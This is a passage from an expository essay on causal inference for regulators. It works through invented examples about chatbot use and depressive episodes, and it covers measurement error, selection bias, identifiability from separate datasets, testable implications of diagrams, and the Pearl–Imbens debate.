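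The assumption here is that the outcome is measured correctly. Moore and colleagues had a language model label messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and compared its labels with those of human readers on 560 messages. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the readers was 0.566, close to the readers' agreement with each other, 0.613. For the label marking messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its abilities, the model's agreement with the readers was only 0.08. The model also had trouble telling role-play from sincere statements, and the researchers warn that users may use euphemisms for suicide.

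OpenAI similarly says that signs of risk can be subtle, spread over many messages or buried in ordinary conversation. In a post about its safeguards, it also wrote that when its system fails to block content, the classifier has usually underestimated the content's severity. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false alarms. The company accepts some false alarms for this reason and notes that when a condition is very rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

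False alarms can make a real effect look small. Suppose 300 of every 100,000 heavy users and 150 of every 100,000 light users were in crisis. A classifier that caught every case but also wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 1,297 heavy users and 1,149 light users in each group of 100,000. Heavy users would be flagged only 13% more often, even though their risk was twice as high.

The opposite error can also easily occur, because people who write more give the classifier more text to classify. In the original invented table, heavy use had no effect, and the adjusted risk was 10% at both levels of use. Suppose the classifier raises no false alarms but detects 80% of the episodes among heavy users and only 40% among light users. It then detects episodes in 24% of distressed heavy users and 12% of distressed light users. Among users who are not distressed, the figures are 4% and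 2%. Adjusting for distress gives a risk of 8% under do(heavy use) and 4% under do(light use), so heavy use appears to double the risk even though it has no effect.

A careful diagram would show the episode and the classifier's flag as separate variables, with an arrow from use to the flag. The adjustment formula correctly computes the effect of use on the flag. A provider could reduce the problem by surveying a random sample of its users about their health, regardless of what they had written, and comparing the classifier's flags with their answers at each level of use.

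### People who stop using the system

Even a perfect health survey of current users would miss those who have left. To estimate an effect from the people in the data, an analyst has to assume there is no selection bias, meaning that how people enter or leave the data does not distort the comparison. That assumption is doubtful if harm makes people leave. In a log, someone who recovers and loses interest, someone who moves to a rival chatbot and someone who dies all look the same, because in each case the messages stop. One participant in Moore and colleagues' study died by suicide during a conversation with the chatbot.

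Model B from the invented data, in which heavy use causes all the harm, shows how much harm a survey can miss when users leave. Suppose 60% of the heavy users who have an episode stop using the chatbot, as do 10% of all other users. At the end of the year, the provider surveys all remaining users, and they all answer truthfully.

| Invented data | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| People at the start | 2,800 | 7,200 |
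| Had an episode | 440 | 560 |
| True risk | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| Still active, had an episode | 176 | 504 |
| Still active, no episode | 2,124 | 5,976 |
| Risk among those still active | 7.7% | 7.8% |

The harm has vanished from the survey. More users would not bring it back, and nor would better questions.

Donated histories can err in the other direction, because people who believe that a chatbot hurt them have more reason to send in their chats. Moore and colleagues sought out such people to describe what happens in these cases, so their 19 logs can't be used to estimate how common the cases are. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) faced a milder version of this problem. It surveyed 1,131 active users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and offered a further $20 for chat histories, but only 237 people (21%) supplied them. The analysis used Heckman selection models,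 which estimate who donates together with the outcome and correct for unrecorded causes that the two share. The correction relies on assumptions about how those causes are distributed. It covers survey respondents who kept their chats private, but not people who had quit Character.AI before the survey.

Logs also leave out people who never used the product. A provider can compare heavy users with light users, but it can't tell from its logs alone what would have happened to either group without the chatbot.

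### Effects on other people

The chatbot diagram includes a person's use and that person's episodes, but it has no arrow from a friend's use to those episodes. It therefore assumes no interference, meaning that nobody's outcome depends on how much other people use the system. But a teenager who confides in a chatbot may stop calling a friend, and the friend may be worse off even if they have never used the chatbot.

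Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that someone who gives up a social media platform still lives among people who use it, like a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. Studies of individuals can therefore find little effect even when the effect on society is large.

Suppose pupils in a school without heavy chatbot use have a 5% risk of an episode. In another school, half the pupils use chatbots heavily. Everyone's risk there is two percentage points higher because friends talk less, and heavy users' own use adds another three points to their risk. Heavy users therefore have a 10% risk and light users 7%, a difference of three points. But if all the heavy users cut back, their risk would fall by five points and everyone else's by two. Comparing the two groups understates the harm because heavy use also raises light users'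 risk. If heavy users instead passed on good advice that lowered everyone's risk, the comparison would overstate the harm.

To study such effects, an analyst needs to know who spends time with whom. A chatbot provider's logs are unlikely to contain this information, and the friend in the example does not appear in them.

### Who may see the data

Most of these gaps would be easier to fill if outsiders could see individual records. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that the industry that might face regulation generates and controls the data that would justify it. They describe how a company can shape the evidence without faking anything, by keeping inconvenient studies to itself. In 2025 four Meta employees alleged that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect such data, and they gave Congress supporting documents. Meta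 replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

A company can also apply different standards to benefits and harms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a Meta study that accepted a benefit to well-being at p < 0.1, a lenient threshold under which chance alone could produce such a result up to 10% of the time. Collaborative research on the 2020 US election used a stricter method that corrects for testing many outcomes at once. Leaving the platform was associated with 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump, but the researchers classed this as not significant because the corrected value was 0.076, which would have passed under the well-being standard. The stricter method is better, but a regulator who reads both papers will see effects judged by inconsistent standards.

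Another technique is to fund sound research on other causes of the harm, including the users themselves. A provider has a strong reason to pay for studies showing that distressed people seek out chatbots, because they support drawing an arrow from distress to chatbot use. With that arrow, the number of preventable episodes in the invented table fell from 222 to zero. The studies may well be right, but the regulator should still ask whether anyone with equal access has looked for evidence of an arrow from use to episodes.

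When researchers cannot obtain records, they can test the product from outside. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published the same day as OpenAI's report on teenagers, describes tests with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of a teenage mode. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, testers wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent received an alert. 凤凰网 reports OpenAI's response that alerts can take hours to activate after linking, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough. Neither side establishes how many real parents should have received an alert but did not, which the provider's records might show.

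Schumacher (2026), in *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, reports that on 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, after it passed 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The act lets vetted researchers request non-public data to study systemic risks, including harm to minors and to mental well-being. The platform's duties under this tier start in January 2027, but they may not cover the chats that a researcher would need to study depression among people who confide in ChatGPT. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that chatting does not necessarily involve a search. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but nobody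 has settled the question.

Britain is further behind. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from the services it regulates, but Orben and colleagues write that these powers were not designed to supply data to independent researchers. Ofcom set out three models for research access in summer 2025, and a law passed that year allows the government to introduce such access. As of June 2026, the government had published no plan to do so. The taskforce's report concerns social media, and a scheme designed for it would not automatically cover chatbots.

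The privacy objection to wider access is serious. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) starts from the position that conversations with AI belong to a private sphere and that passing them to the state is an exception that needs justification. It deals with companies that report users to the police, but people might also confide less if they knew that a health regulator could read their chats. Research rarely requires that kind of access, however. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people had sold through a data company, with names removed, on secure systems, and reported only aggregate results. The extra work for platforms is a smaller obstacle. Orben and colleagues propose that a trusted intermediary accredit researchers and coordinate their requests, partly to reduce that work.

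Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of adverse events, including borderline ones, with researchers and health authorities. To estimate a causal effect, the regulator would also need a random sample of ordinary users, including people who have since left, with the model version recorded for each chat. It would need these users' health outcomes too, which are in medical records that the provider does not hold, so someone would have to link those records to the chat data.

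## When the data come in separate pieces

A regulator may hold a provider's table of chatbot use, a health register of depressive episodes and a survey of distress, with no way to tell which rows belong to the same person. The 2006 completeness theorem does not cover this case because it assumes one table with every recorded variable for the same people.

In the invented example, one table would show 2,800 heavy users among 10,000 adults, and another would show 1,000 adults with episodes. The number of heavy users who had an episode could range from zero to 1,000. A causal diagram can narrow this range, sometimes to a single value, because its missing arrows limit how variables in different tables can be related.

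### Several experiments

Suppose one trial randomises a drug for high blood pressure and another randomises a drug for diabetes. Doctors want to know the risk of cardiovascular disease for patients who take both, but nobody has run that trial. Lee, Correa and Bareinboim, in *General Identifiability with Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, show that the two separate trials can be enough. Writing x1 for the blood pressure drug, x2 for the diabetes drug, w for blood pressure and y for the disease, the formula is:

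P(y|do(x1), do(x2)) = sum over w of P(y|do(x2), w) × P(w|do(x1))

One trial shows what the first drug does to blood pressure, and the other shows how the disease depends on blood pressure in people given the second drug. Whether the two trials are enough to work out the drugs' joint effect depends on the causal diagram. The paper gives four diagrams for this example, and the trials are enough in only two. A provider that had tested two chatbot features in separate experiments would face the same question if a regulator asked about the features' joint effect.

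Lee and colleagues called the problem general identifiability. The data can come from any set of experiments, with or without observational data, but each experiment must measure or set each recorded variable. An algorithm splits the target into one factor per c-component, as in the classical case, and then, for each factor, looks for an experiment that yields it. If some factor cannot be computed from any single experiment, the target is not identified, so the do-calculus remains complete.

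*Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) pointed out a gap in the original proof of this, which did not assume positivity. In the paper's counterexample, two treatments always occur together, so the data include nobody who had only one. The do-calculus still produces a formula for the effect of switching one on and the other off. But two models that produce identical data give different probabilities that two yes-or-no outcomes would match under that intervention, 4/9 in one and 5/9 in the other. A chatbot provider that always released two features together would create the same problem. The 2022 paper added positivity to the definition and proved a new algorithm complete. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (Kivva, Etesami and Kiyavash, 2023) extended the result to effects within a subgroup.

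### Tables with missing columns

Separate research groups rarely measure the same variables. Lee and Shpitser (2020), in *Identification Methods With Arbitrary Interventional Distributions as Inputs*, give the example of a hip replacement trial that recorded only whether patients could walk afterwards. They proved that an algorithm can still be complete if every table is "ancestral", meaning that a table containing a variable also contains every recorded variable with a chain of arrows leading to it, except those the experiment set. A health register that lists episodes but neither use nor distress is not ancestral if other tables record those variables.

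For tables that fail it, Lee and Shpitser offer a search that tries leaving different sets of variables out of the diagram. The search can find correct formulas, but an unsuccessful search does not prove that none exists. It is also impractical for large diagrams because the number of sets grows too quickly.

Leaving a variable out of one step of a calculation can make it possible to estimate an effect from separate studies. Lee and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Effect Identifiability under Partial-Observability*, give the example of estimating the effect of exercise on stroke. A trial of exercise recorded age and blood pressure, while an observational study recorded body mass index, blood pressure and stroke. In their diagram, exercise affects body mass index, which affects blood pressure, which affects stroke. The standard method requires data on how body mass index depends on exercise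 and age, but neither study recorded all three. The analyst can skip that link by using the trial to estimate directly how exercise changes blood pressure at each age, then using the observational study to estimate the effect of blood pressure on stroke, adjusted for body mass index.

A chatbot regulator could copy this design. A trial would set people's level of chatbot use and record their sleep, and a health survey would record bedtime, sleep and episodes but not chatbot use. The two datasets would be enough to estimate the effect of use on episodes, without linking records between them, if use affected episodes only by changing bedtime and therefore sleep, and if the rest of the diagram matched the exercise example.

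### An answer that the rules cannot reach

These results left open whether the do-calculus could derive every answer that a collection of partial tables determines. In their paper on the incompleteness of the do-calculus, Kivva and colleagues proved that it cannot. They call the general problem universal identifiability, where the data can be any collection of observational or experimental tables, each with any selection of columns.

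The counterexample has four recorded variables, X, Z, W and T, and one hidden variable, U. Arrows lead from U to X and Z, from X to W, and from Z to T. Three tables are available, one for X and Z, one for X and T, and one for Z and W. The target is P(w,t), the joint distribution of W and T, but no table includes both variables.

In an invented example, X is chatbot use, Z is loneliness, W is sleep loss and T is depressive symptoms. Each is high (1) or low (−1), and half the population is high on each. A hidden trait affects both chatbot use and loneliness. Chatbot use affects sleep loss, loneliness affects symptoms, and the diagram has no other arrows. The regulator wants to know how many people have both high sleep loss and high symptoms.

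| Invented data, 10,000 people | Both high | Only the first high | Only the second high | Both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use and loneliness | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Use and symptoms | 2,750 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2,750 |
| Loneliness and lost sleep | 2,750 | 2,250 | 2,250 | 2,750 |
| Lost sleep and symptoms (no table) | ? | ? | ? | ? |

The proof that the tables fix the missing row takes three equations, which follow from the diagram:

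P(z,w) = sum over x of P(w|x) × P(x,z)

P(x,t) = sum over z of P(t|z) × P(x,z)

P(w,t) = sum over x and z of P(w|x) × P(x,z) × P(t|z)

If two models fit the diagram and all three tables, they must agree on P(w,t), even if they have different values of P(w|x) and P(t|z). In the equation for P(w,t), summing the terms P(w|x) × P(x,z) over x gives P(z,w), which one table fixes, so replacing one model's P(w|x) with the other's doesn't change P(w,t). Summing the terms P(x,z) × P(t|z) over z gives P(x,t), which another table fixes, so then replacing P(t|z) doesn't change P(w,t) either.

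This argument works without the true values of P(w|x) and P(t|z). Kivva and colleagues prove that the tables do not identify either of them, or the joint distribution of all four variables. To get P(w,t), an analyst finds any P(w|x) that satisfies the equation for P(z,w), multiplies it by P(x,t) and sums over x. If several solutions fit, they all give the same P(w,t). But the do-calculus has no rule for solving simultaneous equations.

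### Why no single formula exists

Besides rewriting expressions, a derivation can only add, subtract, multiply and divide probabilities. If one existed here, it would end in a single fraction, with a polynomial in the table entries above the line and another below it. That fraction would have to give the right answer for every model that fits the diagram. Kivva and colleagues rule this out with a family of models in which each variable is 1 or −1:

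P(x,z) = (1 + c × xz) / 4

P(x,t) = (1 + cb × xt) / 4

P(z,w) = (1 + ca × zw) / 4

P(w,t) = (1 + cab × wt) / 4

The number a measures how strongly X affects W, b measures how strongly Z affects T, and c measures how closely X and Z are associated. Both a and b lie between −1 and 1, and c lies between −1/4 and 1/4. The tables give c, ca and cb, and the target depends on the product cab, which equals ca × cb / c.

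The invented table uses c = 0.2 and a = b = 0.5, so ca and cb are both 0.1. The probability that W and T are both high is then (1 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.2) / 4, or 0.2625. Out of 10,000 people, 2,625 have both high sleep loss and high symptoms.

If c is zero, ca and cb are zero too, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. The answer still exists, because X and Z are independent in that case and so are W and T. The probability that both W and T are high is therefore 0.25.

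No cleverer fraction avoids the problem. Write p for ca and q for cb, and suppose that some fraction R1/R2, with polynomials in c, p and q above and below the line, always gave the right answer. Setting it equal to (1 + pq/c) / 4 and clearing the denominators gives:

pq × R2 = c × (4 × R1 − R2)

This equation holds throughout a region of values with c above zero. Two polynomials that agree throughout such a region agree everywhere, so the equation also holds at c = 0, where the right-hand side is zero. R2 is therefore zero whenever c is zero, for any p and q. So the supposed formula divides by zero for a model that the diagram allows and whose answer is 0.25.

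The paper's definition of completeness is strict. It requires one derivation that works for every model and does not let the analyst solve for new quantities along the way. Within this family, an analyst could always get the right answer by using the division when c is not zero and 0.25 when c is zero, but this method does not meet the definition.

In practice the answer becomes unreliable before c reaches zero. If each table covered 10,000 people, sampling errors of about 0.01 in c, ca and cb would be normal. In the invented example, estimates of 0.191 for c and 0.11 for the other two would move the answer only from 26.25% to 26.6%. If c were 0.01, with a and b still 0.5, the true answer would be 25.1%. Errors of the same size could then give estimates of 0.001 for c and 0.015 for the other two, and an answer of 30.6%. The analyst would at least notice the error, because those estimates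 also imply that a is 15, and a cannot exceed 1.

### What a failed search now means

The target in the counterexample, P(w,t), is the share of people with two characteristics. It involves no intervention and counts as a causal effect only in the technical sense that the set of treatments is empty. The incompleteness theorem therefore does not provide an example of a harm estimate that the do-calculus cannot derive, and it does not show how often such failures occur with real collections of tables. The classical theorem for a single joint table still holds.

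The new result means that if a provider's statisticians fail to derive an effect from a usage table, a register and a survey, they have not shown that the diagram and data leave the effect undetermined. To show that, they would need two models that fit the diagram and every table but have different effects. A regulator can ask for such a pair before it accepts that the existing data are insufficient.

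Methods that solve equations already exist. Lee and Bareinboim's *Causal Identification with Matrix Equations* combines the graphical rules with matrix inverses. One method it builds on suits a regulator whose data don't record a confounder. That method uses a proxy, which is a recorded variable that reflects the confounder, and a separate study of how the two are related.

Suppose nobody recorded distress in the original invented example, but everyone answered a short questionnaire. A study of other people found that the questionnaire flags 80% of those with distress and 10% of those without. In the example, it flags 1,120 of the 2,800 heavy users. If D heavy users are distressed, then 0.8 × D + 0.1 × (2,800 − D) = 1,120, so D is 1,200. Among the 440 heavy users who had an episode, the questionnaire flags 296, and the same calculation gives 360 with distress. The risk for distressed heavy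 users is 360 out of 1,200, or 30%, as in the original table. Repeating this for the other groups recovers the whole table and the true effect of zero. An analyst who adjusted for the questionnaire's flag instead would have found an effect of 4.3 percentage points.

The correction assumes that the questionnaire's error rates do not depend on a person's chatbot use or on whether they have an episode. It also divides by 0.7, the difference between 80% and 10%. If the questionnaire barely distinguished the two groups, this difference would be close to zero, and dividing by it would again turn small errors into large ones.

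Knowing more about the probabilities can also help identify an effect. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) describes a test for identifiability that accepts constraints beyond the diagram and positivity, and gives examples of unidentifiable effects that become identifiable once the analyst adds such constraints.

### One table, but only of users

A provider's logs may form a single table that covers only users. A regulator who asks only about users still faces an identification problem, but a different one with its own conditions, as Abouei, Mokhtarian and Kiyavash (2023) show in *s-ID*. They add a variable S to the diagram, which equals 1 for people in the data, and draw arrows into S from whatever determines who is included. The target is P(y|do(x), S=1).

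One example is the effect of public smoking bans on lung cancer across countries. Older populations may be more likely to adopt bans, and they also have more cancer. If the data cover only countries with young populations, the effect is identified for those countries but not for the whole world. If the data cover only countries with high smoking rates, the effect is not identified even for those countries, because bans influence smoking rates and therefore which countries are included.

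When the analyst has recorded every common cause, the effect of a single treatment is identified in exactly two situations:

- The treatment does not affect inclusion, directly or indirectly. If the outcome is not itself a direct cause of the treatment, the analyst can adjust for the treatment's direct causes, using only data from the subgroup.
- S separates treatment from outcome once the arrows out of the treatment are removed. The risk observed at each level of treatment in the subgroup is then the answer.

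In the chatbot diagram, distress affects both use and episodes. If heavy use also makes people less likely to close their accounts, neither condition holds. The effect among users then cannot be identified, even if the provider has recorded everyone's distress perfectly. Recording distress would have been enough if the data were a table of the whole population.

An identified effect can also describe the wrong group of people, because the notation represents an intervention made before people are selected. In the earlier survey based on Model B, heavy use doubled the risk of an episode, but many of the people harmed had left by the end of the year. Use and episodes had no common cause there, so the second condition holds and the effect is identified. The risk is 7.7% under heavy use and 7.8% under light use. These figures are correct for people who would still be active after each intervention,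 but a regulator needs the risks for everyone who started.

The problem is harder when some causes are hidden. *Causal Effect Identification in a Sub-Population with Latent Variables* (Abouei, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for this case that returns only correct formulas, but does not prove it complete, so the algorithm may fail even when a correct formula exists. The paper also gives an example of what can happen when an analyst ignores selection. Income influences both diet and whether people take a cholesterol drug. In the whole population, the risk of heart disease among people who take the drug equals the risk if everyone took it. But the study covers only one region, and whether a person is included depends on diet and on a hidden genetic risk that also affects heart disease. Inclusion is a collider, so restricting the data to that region links diet to genetic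 risk, and the analyst has to adjust for diet. The ordinary algorithm, run on the region's data as if they covered everyone, returns a formula without that adjustment. A regulator who treats data on users as data on the whole population can make the same mistake, even with a correct diagram of the population.

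## Which parts of a diagram the data can test

Records can sometimes rule out a causal diagram, but they cannot prove it correct. A missing arrow often implies that two recorded variables will be unrelated among people who are alike in certain other ways, and anyone with the records can check this.

### What a missing arrow implies

Suppose a provider publishes a diagram of the invented example. The diagram shows distress causing depressive episodes but having no connection with chatbot use, which the provider justifies by saying that all sorts of people use chatbots. If that were right, distress would be equally common among heavy and light users. In the invented table, 43% of heavy users and 11% of light users had distress, so the diagram is wrong.

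A second diagram has arrows from distress to use and from distress to episodes, but none from use to episodes. The only path between use and episodes runs through distress, so heavy and light users with equal distress should have an equal risk of an episode. Both groups have a 30% risk with distress and a 5% risk without it, so the diagram passes this test.

A causal diagram has a testable implication when some recorded variables separate two others in it. If the diagram is correct, those two must be independent in the data once the analyst holds the separating variables fixed.

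A failed test is more informative than a passed one. A failure means that the first diagram is wrong, barring chance and bad measurement. It does not show how to repair the diagram, because an arrow from distress to use, an arrow from use to distress, or a hidden cause of both could produce the gap. A pass shows only that the records do not contradict the diagram. Other diagrams may pass the same test, and in a small sample a false diagram may pass because the difference is too small to detect.

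Many diagrams imply nothing that the data can test. The diagram used earlier to derive the adjustment formula has an arrow between every pair of variables, so any table of use, distress and episodes would fit it. The front-door diagram with sleep as the mediator also links every pair among use, sleep and episodes, so no analysis of those three variables could have shown that it wrongly omitted the arrow from distress to sleep.

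The assumption that use and episodes share no hidden cause can become testable if the records include the right extra variable. Suppose the provider invites a random half of the invented population to try the chatbot, and that an invitation can affect episodes only by changing use. The invitation doubles heavy use, from 30% to 60% of distressed people and from 10% to 20% of the others. If use and episodes had no hidden common cause, invited and uninvited people at the same level of use would have the same risk of an episode. But invited light users are less likely to be distressed than uninvited ones, so an analyst without records of distress would find a risk of 7.8% among the invited light users and 9.1% among the uninvited. The difference would show that either use and episodes share a hidden cause or the invitation affects episodes in some way other than by changing use.

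### A constraint that survives hidden causes

Hidden variables can make it impossible to test a missing arrow by checking for independence, yet still leave another kind of constraint on the data. Suppose that the invitation affects use, use affects sleep, sleep affects episodes, and unrecorded distress affects both use and episodes. The diagram has no arrow from the invitation to episodes, but no set of recorded variables separates the two. The route through use and sleep stays open unless the analyst holds one of them fixed. But use is a collider, affected by both the invitation and distress, and sleep is an effect of use, so holding either fixed links the invitation to distress and thus to episodes.

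The diagram does imply that if somebody set everyone's sleep to the same amount, invited and uninvited people would have the same risk. The analyst can calculate that risk without records of distress. For short sleep, the analyst finds the risk among short sleepers at each level of use within each invitation group, then averages these risks, weighting each by the share of the whole invitation group at that level of use. In the table below, the risk with short sleep is 40% for distressed people and 10% for the others.

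| Invented data | Invited | Not invited |
|---|---|---|
| Share who use the chatbot heavily | 28% | 14% |
| Risk with heavy use and short sleep | 22.9% | 22.9% |
| Risk with light use and short sleep | 13.3% | 14.9% |
| Risk with short sleep, averaged over use | 16.0% | 16.0% |

The two figures in the last row would differ if the invitation itself upset people. Researchers call this kind of restriction a Verma constraint. In *Do-calculus when the True Graph Is Unknown*, Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Järvisalo wrote that they knew of no algorithm that uses every such constraint to learn diagrams. A regulator can still check a Verma constraint by hand when a provider's diagram implies one.

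### One table under two equivalent diagrams

Diagrams are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. *Causal diagrams in systems epidemiology* gives three diagrams of variables X, Y and Z that all imply that X and Y are independent given Z, although their arrows represent different causal relationships.

Two of these patterns fit the invented table. In one, distress causes both chatbot use and episodes. In the other, heavy use causes distress, which causes episodes. Neither has a direct arrow from use to episodes, and both imply only that heavy and light users with equal distress have equal risk of episodes.

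| Invented data | Distress causes use and episodes | Use causes distress, which causes episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with distress, heavy and light use | 30% and 30% | 30% and 30% |
| Risk without distress, heavy and light use | 5% and 5% | 5% and 5% |
| Result of the test | Pass | Pass |
| Risk if everyone used heavily | 10% | 15.7% |
| Risk if everyone used lightly | 10% | 7.8% |
| Effect of heavy use | 0 points | 7.9 points |
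| Extra episodes among 2,800 heavy users | 0 | About 222 |

In the second diagram, heavy use raises the share of people with distress from 11% to 43%, and distress raises the risk of an episode by 25 points. Multiplying the two increases gives the 7.9 points.

Timing can distinguish the two diagrams, because a cause cannot come after its effect. Suppose a survey measured distress before anyone opened an account, and the people who were already distressed then became heavy users at the rates in the table. Chatbot use could not have caused that distress, so the second diagram would be wrong. If distress had instead been equally common among future heavy and light users, and the gap had appeared only later, the first diagram would be wrong.

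The original table called the variable "prior distress", which assumes that the distress came before the use. Real records may not show which came first. A diagnosis dated after a person's first chat does not show that the distress began after that chat, since people can be unwell for months before they see a doctor. Distress and use may also increase each other. If so, the diagram needs separate variables for distress before and after the use began, and the data must include a measurement of each.

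### Learning the diagram from the records

Some algorithms work in the opposite direction, from the independences in the data to the diagrams that fit them. They assume faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences except those the diagram implies. Faithfulness fails when influences cancel. This nearly happened in Model B's survey of remaining users, where departures hid almost all of the harm. An algorithm given that survey would probably treat use and episodes as unrelated. Exact cancellation would be a rare coincidence, but near-cancellation looks the same in a finite sample.

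Even with faithfulness, the algorithm usually returns a whole class of equivalent diagrams. Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence*, showed how to try to identify an effect without choosing one of them. Their method represents the class as a partial ancestral graph, which has ordinary arrow ends where all the diagrams agree and circles where they differ. The effect counts as identified only if every diagram in the class gives the same formula for it. Their algorithm is complete, so when it fails, the effect is not identified under at least one diagram in the class. Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Identification under Markov equivalence*, extended the result to effects within subgroups. The proof assumes that the analyst knows exactly which independences hold, which no finite sample can guarantee.

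The method can succeed when the records contain enough unrelated causes of use. Suppose that receiving an invitation and having a phone that came with the chatbot installed are unrelated in the population but related among heavy users, and that neither is related to episodes among people with the same level of use. The first pattern shows that use is a collider between the two. The second then shows that use affects episodes and shares no hidden cause with them. Every diagram in the class therefore gives the same answer, the crude difference in risk.

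The algorithm fails on the invented table. The table's partial ancestral graph links use to distress and distress to episodes, with a circle at both ends of each link. Jaber and colleagues proved that an effect is not identified if a possible causal path from the treatment begins with a link that might conceal a common cause. The link between use and distress might conceal one, so the algorithm correctly gives no answer for a class of diagrams whose effects include zero and 7.9 points.

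Hyttinen and colleagues generated random diagrams with five recorded variables and compared the effects an analyst could identify from the true diagram with those identifiable from its equivalence class. When the treatment did affect the outcome, the true diagram often gave a formula for the effect, but the class almost never did. Most of the class's successes were cases where the data showed that the treatment had no effect. Giving the algorithm the true causal order of the variables helped only a little, because the order does not rule out hidden common causes.

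For the invented table, if we knew that distress came before use and use before episodes, every diagram left in the class would give an effect of zero, even allowing for hidden causes. But this depends on the risks matching exactly at each level of distress, and on faithfulness. Faithfulness would fail if, for example, heavy use added three points to everyone's risk while some unrecorded advantage of heavy users lowered theirs by three points.

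If the risks did not match, the regulator would be in a situation that Hyttinen and colleagues work through, with three variables in a known order and no independences. Their algorithm returns four answers, each correct for some of the diagrams that fit:

- the difference after adjusting for the first variable, here distress
- the crude difference
- no effect
- no identifiable effect

Dated records can rule out use as a cause of the earlier distress, but they still leave several possible answers for the effect of use on episodes. For example, if one hidden cause affects both distress and use, and another affects both distress and episodes, the unadjusted difference is right. Distress is then a collider, a common effect of the two hidden causes, and adjusting for it creates a bias.

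### The dispute over diagrams drawn by experts

Since data leave so much open, experts have to supply most of a diagram. Guido Imbens, an economist at Stanford University, considers finding the diagram much harder than identification, the part that the completeness theorem covers. In *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), he summarises the method as offering answers to anyone who first explains how the world works.

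Imbens uses Pearl's diagram of soil fumigants and oats to illustrate the problem. He adds an arrow from the bird population to the yield, because birds might eat the seeds, and another from fumigation to the bird population, because fumigation might change what the birds have to eat. He writes that anyone who has attended an economics seminar knows how easy it is to argue for a link and how hard it is to convince an audience that there is none. He thinks this is especially true in the social sciences, where most effects that could exist do exist.

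Imbens makes a similar complaint about Pearl's example of smoking, tar and cancer. The statistician David Freedman had objected that the hidden gene might affect tar deposits and that smoking might cause cancer other than through tar. Imbens adds that a hazardous workplace might affect both tar and cancer. In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and his co-author Dana Mackenzie answered Freedman by deferring to cancer specialists. Imbens argues that if nobody who uses the method's standard example will defend its assumptions, it is hard to believe that many convincing examples exist.

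In *On Imbens's Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, Pearl (2020) concedes that there is "much truth" in the complaint about missing real-world examples, but blames economists for rejecting diagrams. He compares their studies to a fleet of leaky boats without a compass, and points out that nobody can objectively verify the assumptions behind those studies either. In a 2014 post on his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, he said he had repeatedly challenged economists to find the testable implications of their own models and had received no reply.

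Imbens, however, prefers studies in which something other than opinion supports at least one assumption. For example, if a provider chooses at random whom to invite, the diagram has no arrows into the invitation, regardless of anyone's beliefs about chatbots. The assumption that distress does not affect sleep lacks such support if it rests only on an expert's opinion.

In *The tale wagged by the DAG*, the epidemiologists Krieger and Davey Smith (2016) discuss pellagra, a disease common in orphanages in the American South in the early twentieth century. One theory held that infected children brought it into the orphanages, and another that the orphanages caused it by serving contaminated corn. Krieger and Davey Smith point out that diagrams of the two theories would contain the same elements with the arrows reversed. Neither theory explained why the staff stayed well. Joseph Goldberger proposed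 that the children were ill because their diet lacked a nutrient, which later research identified as niacin. This also explained why the disease was seasonal and why it was rarer among the northern poor, who ate less corn. He tested his theory with experiments on people and animals.

Krieger and Davey Smith conclude that researchers should combine studies whose likely errors are unrelated. For example, babies whose mothers smoked during pregnancy weigh less at birth, but mothers who smoke may also differ in other ways. If those differences fully explained the lower weight, the father's smoking should show a similar association, but the association is much weaker. Studies comparing siblings whose mother smoked during only one of the pregnancies also find a difference in weight. Each of these studies could be wrong, but they are unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason.

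Pearl (2018), in *Comments on “The Tale Wagged by the DAG”*, replied that errors in the model threaten every approach, and that combining evidence from different populations requires causal diagrams. He claimed that diagrams minimize such errors because they display the assumptions and make testable implications easy to find. The second reason doesn't apply to a diagram with no testable implications, such as the three-arrow diagram of chatbot use, distress and episodes.

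Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, give a reply that depends less on testing. They describe a procedure in which researchers define the effect they want to estimate, state the assumptions needed to estimate it, and then calculate how much the result would change if those assumptions were somewhat wrong. They also argue that precision is worth the trouble in epidemiology because the size of an effect matters, not only whether it exists.

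Krieger and Davey Smith (2017), in *FACEing reality*, agreed that diagrams can be very useful but answered that real studies rarely, if ever, satisfy the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. They quoted the biologist Lancelot Hogben's 1933 warning about "flawless algebra" that hides assumptions with no factual basis. The two sides disagree less than their language suggests, since neither believes that usage records alone can establish a diagram. Regulators can learn from the pellagra case to look for facts outside the table that one diagram explains and its rivals do not, such as the staff staying healthy.

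### A diagram that a company must publish in advance

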